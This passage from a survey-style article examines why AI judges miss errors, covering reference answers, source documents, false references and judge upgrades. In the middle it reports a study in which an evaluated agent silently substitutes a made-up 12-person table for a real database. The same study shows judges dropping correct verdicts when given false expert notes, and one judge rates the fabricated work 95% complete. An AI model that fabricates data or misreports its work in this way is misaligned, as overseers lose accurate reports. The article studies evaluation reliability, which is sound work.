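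But GPT-4o's overall scores suggest that it had correctly answered the questions behind roughly 80% of the pairs. In every 100 pairs, about nine misses would come from those questions and about seven from questions it got wrong, so about half of its misses were on questions it could answer. Expert references removed around 11 of the 16 misses, and about half of those 11 were also on questions it could answer.

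### Own, expert and wrong references

When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had answered incorrectly. A wrong reference gave the judge a reason to reject correct answers. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a similar pattern with 11 judges. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, self-written references improved grading only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions.

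Expert references helped a small judge outperform a larger one that had no references. When the judges graded one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with expert references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without any.

A reference can itself be wrong. One question in the original MT-Bench gives the corners of a triangle as (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) and asks for its area, which is 3, but the reference contains a sign error and gives the area as zero. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges wrong references, the judges rejected many correct answers. Unrelated references didn't have this effect, so the judges were evidently responding to the content of the reference rather than its presence. Judges sometimes did worse with a slightly wrong reference than with none, although GPT-4o occasionally overruled one.

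*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that models marked structured physics questions better when given a correct solution and worse when given a false one.

GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as expert-written references once people had checked that they were correct. Checking takes less work than writing references from scratch. However, a judge that uses its own answers as references tends to favour its own work more. Even correct references can be incomplete, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges relying only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out.

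### From a wrong answer to a missing fact

These results look like strong evidence that missing knowledge causes misses. The argument runs as follows:

1. A judge that answers a question wrongly lacks knowledge that the question requires.
2. It grades other answers to that question badly because it lacks this knowledge.
3. A correct reference helps by supplying the knowledge.
4. The improvement therefore measures how many misses were due to missing knowledge.

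A judge's wrong answer is only weak evidence that it lacks a fact. BFF-Bench consists of maths and reasoning questions, many of which require both a rule and a calculation, so a judge that knows how to account for leased telephones may still get the total wrong. A judge may also answer a question correctly but lack the fact it needs to catch the error in another answer. For example, it may correctly advise a patient with a mechanical heart valve to stay on warfarin without knowing that dabigatran is contraindicated.

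Other factors might also explain why judges grade badly on the questions they get wrong. These questions are probably harder on average, and so harder to grade even for a judge with all the relevant facts. The judges also graded some of their own answers. A judge that favours its own answer will agree with people less often when that answer is wrong and more often when it is right. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed more wrong answers, on average, when the answers were their own.

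The reference also supplies more than one fact. For the telephone lease, it includes the rule, the method and the final figure of $7,875, so a judge can just compare figures. A test of whether the judge lacks domain knowledge would supply only the rule that telephones count as low-value items.

The annotators graded against the same references and were instructed to treat them as correct even if they found an error. One expert reference gives a loan-to-value ratio of 33.24%, although its own figures work out at 33.26%. That slip is harmless, but if a reference contained a serious mistake, a judge would have to accept the mistake to agree with the annotators. The annotators were also sometimes unsure. For one answer about the risk of a two-stock portfolio, one annotator chose "incorrect" and two chose "not sure".

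References removed about three-quarters of GPT-4o's misses on questions it couldn't answer, or roughly a third of all its misses. This is a generous estimate of how many misses missing knowledge caused in that group, because some of the improvement must come from correcting calculation errors and from the standard that the judge and the annotators shared.

### Hard questions or ignorant judges

We can partly separate difficulty from knowledge by comparing different judges on equally hard questions. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 15 models and more than 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. On problems of medium difficulty, models that could solve more problems also graded more accurately, with a correlation above 0.9. Difficulty alone can't explain this, although better solvers may also be better at reading and reasoning in general.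 On hard problems, better solvers graded barely better, and in maths their accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

As problems got harder, judges rejected more correct answers, but they didn't get clearly better or worse at catching wrong ones. Judges often worked out their own solution and compared it with the answer. In 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. A judge that can't answer a question may therefore reject more correct answers without missing more errors.

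A simple model explains why. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, assume that a judge without a reference answers the question itself and passes any answer that matches its own. Let c be the chance that the judge's own answer is right, and k the number of possible answers. Then:

chance of passing a right answer = c

chance of passing a wrong answer = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

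The second formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If the judge has a 40% chance of answering a four-option question correctly, it passes 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so it raises many false alarms but misses few errors. If c falls to 25%, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, and its verdicts are worthless. When answers are free text, k is very large and two models rarely make the same mistake by chance, so the judge should miss almost no errors, even if it knows very little.

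Real judges miss far more than that. One reason is that models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that judging accuracy generally rose with solving accuracy. But stronger solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers or those of another model in the same family.

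Judges may also accept the answer in front of them instead of working out their own. All 11 judges tested by Lin and colleagues overestimated the share of correct answers, by averages of 11 to 22 percentage points. Convincing wrong answers are also harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

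### Later tests of the link

Chen and colleagues point out that a judge can look competent just by recognising easy questions. Most answers to easy questions are right and most answers to hard ones are wrong, so a judge that scores only the question will still beat chance. To remove this effect, they compared right and wrong answers to the same question. On factual questions, Claude Sonnet's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.74, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On research-level maths questions with five options, Sonnet answered 27% correctly, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and its AUC was 0.49.

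This supports the main finding of *No Free Labels* with different questions and a different judge. Its pairwise results already avoid the problem of easy questions, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. But this comparison doesn't show whether a judge graded badly because it lacked facts or because it couldn't do the maths.

Lin and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 91% on questions it could answer and 35% on the rest. This gap is weaker confirmation than it looks, because F1 depends heavily on how many of the graded answers are right. Suppose a judge always passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its F1 is 0.90 if 80% of the answers are right, but 0.51 if only 20% are. Questions the judge can't answer will usually be too hard for the weaker models it grades, so most of the answers to them will be wrong.

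When Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the graded answer was right, the correlation between answering and grading was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases. Their conclusion that the two abilities are largely independent goes too far. If a judge answers 70% of questions correctly and grades 75% of answers correctly, a simple correlation of 0.25 would mean that it grades about 82% of answers correctly on questions it can answer and 58% on the others. That difference is large for anyone using the judge, even though the correlation is weak.

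### Judges that can answer but still grade wrongly

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case in *S2J*, where judges can answer the questions. The judges chose the wrong answer in 15% to 35% of comparisons on problems that they had solved themselves. When the prompt included the true answer, all the judges reached about 95% accuracy.

In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly on its own, so it had what it needed to spot a wrong answer. As a judge, it still preferred an answer that gave the point as (2, 2) and the sum as 4, and it criticised the correct answer for using (8, 2).

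These judges may have guessed the right answers to some of the problems they "could solve". Qwen2.5-7B misjudged 45% of the problems it had solved on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. It still misjudged 34% of those it had solved on MATH, a set of competition problems where guessing helps much less.

Training can make a judge use more of its knowledge. Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B both for solving the problem while grading and for reaching the right verdict. Its average failure rate on problems it could solve fell from 37% to 21%. Rewarding only the verdict reduced the rate to 30%, and rewarding only the solution raised it to 45%. Solving problems better evidently doesn't help unless the judge bases its verdict on the solution.

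### When checking is easier than answering

A judge can sometimes grade an answer that it couldn't have produced. One question in BFF-Bench is to find the yield to maturity, or overall annual return, of a three-year bond that pays 3.5% a year and costs 102.55. Finding the yield takes trial and error or a financial calculator. To check a proposed yield, the judge only has to discount the bond's payments at that rate and compare the total with the price. At 2.61% the payments are worth 102.54, so that answer is right to within rounding. At 3.5% they are worth 100, so that answer is wrong.

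In the telephone lease example, a judge has no such shortcut for checking the accounting rule. It can check the arithmetic behind $7,875, but it cannot confirm from the answer alone that IFRS 16 treats telephones as low-value items.

Chen and colleagues' model excludes tasks that a judge can check easily, for example by looking at the units or a single step of a proof. In Lu and colleagues' tests, which ranged from Sudoku to factual recall, filtering answers with a judge helped most on mathematical and logical tasks. The physics study found that models marked scientific plots much as people did, even without a reference, and suggests that they could do so because plots have visible features to check. Knowledge gaps can still matter in medicine and law, where many errors concern facts that a judge can't derive from the answer.

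Seeing an answer can also help a judge solve the question. Chen and colleagues' model predicted that Claude Haiku, which solved 54% of GPQA questions, would reach an AUC of at most 0.69 as a judge. Haiku reached 0.79, higher than Claude Sonnet's 0.74, although Sonnet solved more of the questions. Haiku may have followed reasoning that it couldn't have produced alone. But mixing easy and hard questions in this comparison could have inflated Haiku's score.

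When the judge is checking facts, this kind of help depends on what the answers contain. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models store many facts they fail to recall, and a correct answer may prompt the judge to recall one. If one answer recommends dabigatran and the other warns that it is unsafe with a mechanical valve, the judge only has to recognise that the warning is true. A judge that sees only the answer recommending dabigatran has to think of the contraindication itself. That may be one reason the judges in Son and colleagues' study named more errors when they saw both answers.

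## Giving the judge sources, and when it overrides what it is given

Expert reference answers prevent many misses, but someone has to write them, and a developer grading new questions usually has none. Source documents are easier to get. The developer can put a drug's official label in the prompt, or let the judge search for it. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that the judge could retrieve outside information in only 8 of 49 studies.

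### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues ran three judges with and without the source in the prompt, changing nothing else. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, including the source raised the judges' balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct statements that the judge passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.795 with the documents, higher than the 0.587 Claude Opus 4.8 scored without them, although Opus's list prices are 10 to 17 times those of Gemini.

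Balanced accuracy can rise because the judge misses fewer errors or because it raises fewer false alarms. Here are both rates for Gemini on three kinds of material, with some of them worked out from its balanced accuracy:

| Material | Misses, no source | Misses, with source | False alarms, no source | False alarms, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked against documents | 42% | 26% | 43% | 15% |
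| Sentences in news summaries | 7% | 16% | 80% | 31% |
| Short answers to questions | 17% | 15% | 54% | 15% |

With the documents, misses on the checked claims fell by more than a third, but fewer false alarms still accounted for almost two-thirds of the improvement. On news summaries, Gemini missed more errors with the article than without it, because without it Gemini had flagged nearly everything and so caught nearly every error.

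False alarms do harm when a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had a small model revise its answers after reading a judge's complaints. The share of correct answers fell by 7 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged without the supporting information, and rose by 16 points when it had the information. With Gemini as the judge, the share fell by 4 points without the information and rose by 1 point with it.

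In another test, people had marked 562 errors in answers that a model wrote from retrieved passages. Gemini found 366 of the errors without the passages and 514 with them. But these counts depend on a small model that decided whether each of Gemini's complaints matched a marked error. When the researchers instead gave credit for any complaint that quoted the faulty text, Gemini found 95% of the errors without the passages and 92% with them.

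Even an irrelevant source can make a judge look better at finding errors. On a subset of these answers, Gemini's detection rate was 61% without a source, 76% with a source for a different question, and 92% with the right one. The wrong source produced about half the rise, apparently by making the judge complain more. False complaints per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9 with the wrong source and fell to 7.5 with the right one.

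Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho. No person checked the matching of complaints to errors. Before the relevant runs, they recorded 83 testable predictions in a private repository that outsiders can't check. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of their theory's numerical predictions failed, but having the source still helped all three judges across several datasets.

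### Facts in a document and facts a professional knows

Most of these errors are unlike the dabigatran error, because no professional training would teach a judge what a particular news article says. So it isn't surprising that Opus without the documents did worse than Gemini with them, and this result doesn't show that a more knowledgeable judge would miss as many drug errors. The dabigatran contraindication appears in the drug's label, in textbooks and on many web pages, so a strong judge may already know it and gain nothing from the label.

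The short answers are closer to a test of knowledge, because a well-informed judge could know some of the facts. On these answers, the supporting information cut false alarms from 54% to 15% but barely changed the misses. Zhou, Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern as problems got harder.

Kumar and colleagues also found that Gemini graded these answers better when the prompt left out the question. False alarms fell from 54% to 20%, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. They suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and reject anything that differed from it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this is only one possible explanation. If it is right, some of the judge's mistakes came from false information in the model rather than missing facts.

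### When a correct reference causes false alarms

A reference answer can also lead a judge to reject correct statements. For the news summaries, Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini the article and a correct summary written by a person. Compared with giving it the article alone, this reduced misses from 16% to 7% but raised false alarms from 31% to 70%. Given only the human summary, Gemini flagged 85% of the correct sentences.

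Two good summaries of an article can include different details. A judge that treats one as the standard may object to anything that summary leaves out, even if the article supports it. The same could happen with medical advice. Suppose the reference answer tells the patient with the mechanical heart valve to stay on warfarin, and a chatbot gives the same advice but adds that some patients can test their blood at home. The addition is correct and useful, but the judge may call it unsupported because the reference doesn't mention it.

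References work better when a question has only one right answer. On the short answers, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer alone, compared with 0.852 with the supporting information. Part of this advantage is trivial, since a correct answer repeats the reference. But misses also fell slightly, from 15% to 12%. The finance and maths questions in *No Free Labels*, where expert references helped so much, also mostly have a single right answer.

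Source documents can cause the same confusion between claims the text contradicts and claims it doesn't mention. *LLMpedia* (2026) used a judge to check a language model's encyclopedic claims against retrieved text, with the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". In a sample of 99 claims, the judge marked 33 as refuted, while a human expert who read the same text marked 24 that way. Agreement was lowest for "refuted", which the researchers attribute to disagreement over whether the text contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it.

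Requiring evidence for each objection helps a little. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences in the source and told Gemini to cite one for every objection, false objections fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the detection rate dropped by only half a point.

### When the judge's own belief wins

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges accept supplied information that contradicts what they learned in training. The study gave 13 judges deliberately false reference answers to general-knowledge and science questions. Their task was to grade answers by the reference alone.

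One question is about what Iceland is made up of. The original reference is "volcanoes", and the false one is "glaciers". Given the false reference, a judge that follows instructions should pass an answer that names glaciers and fail one that names volcanoes. "Glaciers" is a plausible swap, but random swaps took the false reference from another question and could be absurd, such as Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*.

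On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Here are the results for seven of the judges:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Failed the true answer, as the false reference required | Passed the false answer that matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 50% | 86% | 14% |
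| GPT-5 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 36% | 42% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93% | 35% | 23% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 99% | 49% | 84% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99% | 85% | 75% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning version | 98% | 58% | 24% | 93% |

The last two columns show that GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, so its score of 50% did not come from guessing. It rejected true answers because they didn't match the reference, and it usually rejected false answers even though they matched it.

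The fourth column matters most for misses, since it covers cases where the judge presumably believes an answer that the reference contradicts. The same would be true of a judge that thinks dabigatran suits every patient when its reference says to stay on warfarin. GPT-4o passed only 14% of such answers, so a reference would probably correct most misses of this kind, but Qwen 2.5 72B passed 77%. With plausible swaps, which are more like disagreements in real grading, GPT-4o passed 6%, GPT-5 4% and Qwen 2.5 72B 59%.

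Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the judges' beliefs cause the problem. In another test, they took questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could use a changed reference as long as it matched their own answer. The judges also overrode false references more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, about which they probably had weaker beliefs.

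This suggests that a source will help more with a missing fact than with a false belief. A judge that has never learned whether dabigatran is safe with a mechanical valve has no belief that conflicts with the drug's label, but one document may not be enough to correct a wrong or outdated rule that the judge learned from thousands of pages.

The researchers also conclude that the problem persists as models become more capable. In some model families, it does persist as models get larger. On SciQ with random swaps, accuracy fell by 42 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and by 58 for the 72B version. But the results for GPT-5 contradict the broader claim. Across four datasets and both kinds of swap, GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, while GPT-4o lost at least 8.4 in every test.

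Training a model to reason before it answers may explain part of the difference. The ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen 3 30B are the same size, but the ordinary version lost 49 points on SciQ and the reasoning version lost 14. Such training isn't always enough, since the reasoning version of the 4B model still lost 40. Asking for reasoning in the prompt isn't enough either. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step increased its loss on this test from 49 to 66 points, because the model used the extra steps to argue against the reference. Explicitly telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34.

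A judge is sometimes right to ignore a reference, since references can be wrong. The references in Lee and colleagues' experiment were all false, and some were absurd enough to suggest a clerical error. The experiment measures how often judges follow false references, so we can't use it to estimate how often they reject a true medical or legal source.

### What search finds and misses

A judge needs only a small part of the source if that part is relevant to the claim. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% with the whole source. In a separate test, hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered detection from 92% to 87%. In specialised fields, finding the right passage is the harder problem.

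In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) had GPT-4o check 500 everyday statements about US Supreme Court rulings. It had to label each one as supported, refuted or overruled by a later case, and name the cases that justified the label. It labelled 60.0% correctly without web search and 57.4% with it. The 13-statement difference could easily be chance, but search clearly didn't produce a large improvement. Labelling every statement "supported" would have scored 56%.

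According to Putta and colleagues, search often returned only loosely related cases. It also returned cases outside the benchmark's list of 3,299, which the scoring didn't accept as evidence. These unlisted cases lower the score for naming the right cases, but they don't directly explain why more labels weren't correct.

Relevant cases are hard to find partly because people and courts use different words. Someone might say that the Supreme Court banned school prayer, while the ruling says that state officials may not compose an official state prayer. A standard keyword search found only 25% of the relevant cases in its first ten results. A search model trained on statements from the benchmark found about 85%. Putta and colleagues didn't then give these cases to GPT-4o, so we don't know how many more labels it would have got right.

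Search can also find a relevant rule but miss the one that determines the answer. *Beyond Case Law* includes a question to South Korea's fire agency about a building with an open-air corridor. A storey counts as "windowless", and so needs more fire equipment, if its openings are too small relative to its floor area. The fire-safety decree sets the required ratio but refers to another decree for how to measure floor area. A judge that finds only the first decree could accept an answer based on the wrong floor area.

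Across 876 real questions, keyword search found 23% of the relevant provisions in its first ten results. The best method, which also followed citations between provisions, found 55% in its first ten results and 75% in its first fifty. These tests measured search for models that answer questions, but a judge using the same search would lack the same provisions.

A judge that does its own searches also has to decide what to look up. If nothing in the dabigatran answer seems wrong, it might check only whether the drug needs routine blood tests, and find that the answer is right about that. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a more systematic approach, in which a model first identifies the kind of content in an answer, then chooses between a web-based fact checker for long factual answers and code execution for maths and programming.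 Even a thorough fact checker could pass the dabigatran answer if it checked each statement separately, because the statements about the drug may be true in general and the error lies in recommending it to this patient.

Judges can do very well when they are given the document that settles the question, as they did with Shah and colleagues' record of replaced internet standards. The weak results for search in law may therefore be due more to what the search retrieves than to how judges use it, although no study here separates the two.

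### Judges that find the evidence and then set it aside

Some judges gather the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases or search the web to check an AI agent's work. Each judge assessed the work three times normally and three times with a false note in the prompt. The note stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that it had failed or succeeded, whichever contradicted the judge's usual verdict. With the note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

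In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and that the required fields were right. It passed the work when it was given no note about the result. When it was given a note saying that the agent had failed, it acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the work.

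A panel of three models classified the mistaken reversals. For the two Claude judges, 67% and 75% of the reversals were cases like this one, where the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. More facts wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the judge had already found what it needed. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon.

A false note can also cause a miss by ending the judge's investigation early. Another agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but made up a table of 12 people and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge counted the records in the real database, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. Given a false note that the work was complete, the judge looked only at the made-up table. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data, but called this a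 minor concern and rated the work 95% complete.

On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success, so false alarms were more common. The tasks were mostly programming, file management and database work, and the notes were much blunter than a typical reviewer's comment. But even a remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

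These judges abandoned their own correct findings too easily, whereas many of Lee and colleagues' judges kept to their beliefs despite instructions. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different models and tasks. A developer who adds material to a prompt has to check both that the judge uses a correct source and that it can reject a wrong opinion.

Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best was a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. With the warning, the note overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Only about a third of such corrections came from a better investigation, so many of those the warning prevented were probably luck.

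## Whether stronger judges miss fewer errors or different ones

A developer who can't supply sources for every question might switch to a stronger judge and hope that its training covered the facts. Newer models have more factual knowledge, so they should miss fewer errors for lack of it, but an expensive judge without sources can still do worse than a cheap one with them.

However, a new judge with a lower miss rate may still miss errors that the old one caught, or its remaining misses may cluster in a few kinds of error. In either case, the gap between judges and experts shifts to different errors. The gap closes if misses fall for every kind of error that experts care about.

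Suppose experts have confirmed 100 errors in a set of medical answers. The old judge misses 40 of them, and the new judge misses 25, including 15 that the old judge also misses.

| | New judge catches | New judge misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge catches | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Old judge misses | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The new judge catches 25 errors that the old judge missed, but misses 10 that the old judge caught. Those 10 could do real harm if staff have learned to double-check only the kinds of error that the old judge overlooked. Some of the 10 may reflect random variation between runs. Running the old judge twice on the same 100 errors would show how many verdicts change without an upgrade.

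Now suppose that 80 of the errors are false statements and 20 are missing warnings. The old judge overlooked 28 false statements and 12 missing warnings, while the new one overlooks 11 and 14. The total has fallen from 40 to 25, but the new judge overlooks slightly more missing warnings, and they now make up 56% of the total, up from 30%.

### How the gap can move with the same judge

The gap can also change when the judge stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a judge removes 15 wrong answers and no correct ones. Five of the remaining 85 answers are wrong, so the error rate has fallen from 20% to 5.9%. The judge caught 75% of the original errors but would catch none of the remaining five, although its knowledge is the same.

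After the filtering, experts have to read 17 answers to find each remaining error, compared with five before. Users see only the errors that the judge misses, so the judge will seem much worse to them than it did in testing.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. If the judge catches wrong doses but not contraindications, training on its scores will teach the chatbot to get doses right, but won't discourage it from recommending dabigatran to patients with mechanical heart valves.

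A new judge that catches three of the five remaining errors would reduce the error rate to 2 in 82, or 2.4%. However, the developer shouldn't use the filtered answers to decide which judge is better, because the only errors left in them are ones the old judge missed. A new judge could look better on those answers even if it missed most of the 15 errors the old judge caught. A fair comparison needs the original 100 answers.

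The graded models also get stronger over time, and their mistakes become harder to catch, so a judge may have to improve just to keep its miss rate steady.

### What upgrades change

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested upgrades within two model families. It compared Qwen3 judges ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, on the same sets of answers.

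Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one produced a robust gain. On LLMBar, where the judge must choose between a superficially appealing answer and a better one, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%, and the largest model reached 68%. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest model scored 77% and the smallest 78%. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the pairwise tests.

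Yang and colleagues compared two judges using McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong. In the example of 100 errors, those are the 25 fixed misses and the 10 new ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But the test can't distinguish an upgrade that changes nothing from one that fixes 20 misses and introduces 20 others. It also can't show whether the new misses are of a different kind.

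Some weaknesses shrank as accuracy rose. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts, but only 12% to 15% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. Part of stronger judges' advantage is therefore more consistent grading rather than more knowledge.

These tests mostly used general preference data. Finding out whether stronger judges catch the errors that professionals catch requires comparisons with professionals.

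### Comparisons with physicians

In *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions on difficult medical cases, Bokov, Panin and colleagues warn that a judge that matches physicians on one criterion may not match them on another. They cite a multicentre study by Shi and colleagues, *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases* (2026), in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. A few eccentric graders are unlikely to explain the difference among so many physicians, but it doesn't establish that the judges lacked medical knowledge.

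Bokov and colleagues also cite a study in Rwanda, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), in which local clinicians and five judges rated answers to community health workers' questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge | Criteria matched (of 11) | Compared with the clinicians | Effect of length on the odds of a higher score |
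|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Similar on average | × 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | More lenient | × 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much harsher | × 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much more lenient | × 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | More lenient | × 1.98 |

The last column gives the factor by which the odds of a higher score increase when an answer is one standard deviation longer. The factor was 1.20 for both the clinicians and GPT-5, a mild preference for length, but GPT-5 scored far too harshly. Claude's scores came closest to the clinicians', but it favored long answers much more than they did. Claude may therefore have reached similar averages for quite different reasons.

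All five judges failed on the criterion of avoiding demographic bias, giving almost every answer a perfect score while the clinicians marked some answers down. They may have done this because they didn't know Rwanda well, but they didn't fail this way when rating how well the answers reflected the local context. Williams and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' main advantage overall was contextual clinical knowledge, but they didn't test this by giving the judges Rwandan guidelines.

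The clinicians' ratings are an imperfect standard too. Most of the evaluators had three years of experience, and they strongly favoured answers written by other clinicians.

The Rwandan study used judges from 2025. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) included newer ones and found that the best judge varied by task. On emergency-room cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 91% of the time, slightly more than physicians agreed with one another (88%). On the Landmark Diagnostic Cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, but Claude and GPT-5 did so only 28% to 30% of the time. GPT-5's scores on those cases averaged 15 points below the physicians', so many of its disagreements were probably false alarms. The five smaller open models were generally further from the physicians than these three, which suggests that capability helps, although a judge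 that does well on one task may do poorly on another.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found errors in the opposite direction. Two clinicians and four judges decided whether 50 answers handled uncertainty appropriately when important information was missing. GPT-5.5 passed 16 answers that the clinicians had failed and failed only one that they had passed. Grok, the judge closest to the clinicians, passed 10 that they had failed and failed 4 that they had passed. Together with the judges' pass rates, these counts imply that the clinicians failed 23 answers, so GPT-5.5 missed about 70% of the bad answers and Grok about 43%. But the clinicians themselves differed in strictness, with one passing 52% of the answers and the other 70%.

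A judge has to know which missing test result would change the advice before it can object to an overconfident answer. The counts don't show whether these judges lacked that knowledge.

A judge sometimes disagrees with experts because it favours its own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and three judges compared AI systems' answers to clinicians' questions. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on the best system but not on the order of the rest. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did worst largely because of this bias, which was strongest on accuracy and clinical usefulness and which more medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily correct.

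Judges can agree closely with clinicians overall and still miss every case of one kind. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to pressure from simulated emergency patients. Two clinicians and a panel of three judges classified 95 conversations. On whether the model had given in, kappa between the panel and each clinician was at least 0.936, as high as between the two clinicians. But one clinician found five conversations where the model had avoided the issue and the other found ten, while the panel found none. The panel apparently counted evasive answers as appropriate refusals, since it recorded 53 such refusals, compared with 42 for the clinician who found ten evasions.

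Judges can do well throughout a task if its categories are clear. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement (kappa 0.852) between its judge and physicians on answers to patients' questions about surgery. Both used the same four categories, and the judge was not systematically lenient or harsh.

Together, the medical studies suggest that stronger judges miss different errors rather than fewer, but they can't settle the question. None of them ran an old and a new judge on the same expert-confirmed errors and counted the misses that disappeared and the new ones that appeared.

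### When more knowledge may not help

Newer models haven't clearly improved on some judging tasks that depend less on facts. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model matched the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

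With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 60% runs from about 50% to 70%. The best model in August may therefore have been barely better than guessing, and the newer models may not be worse. Only a score below about 40% would be clear evidence that a judge prefers what the researchers reject.

Missing facts probably don't explain most of these results. Choosing between two proposals requires judging which problem matters more and which experiment will be informative, and those answers can't be looked up. Anthropic, which developed *TASTE*, therefore used agreement with researchers as the standard. To find cases where researchers agreed, it had them discuss their disagreements and kept only the labels they felt strongly about. One reader objected that the researchers had too little time, apparently about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models had too little information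 because they couldn't search the web.

If an AI judge misses an error in drug advice because it doesn't know a contraindication for dabigatran, someone can tell it. A stronger model could catch many such errors and still be no better at deciding which of two sound treatment plans is wiser.

### Errors that judges share

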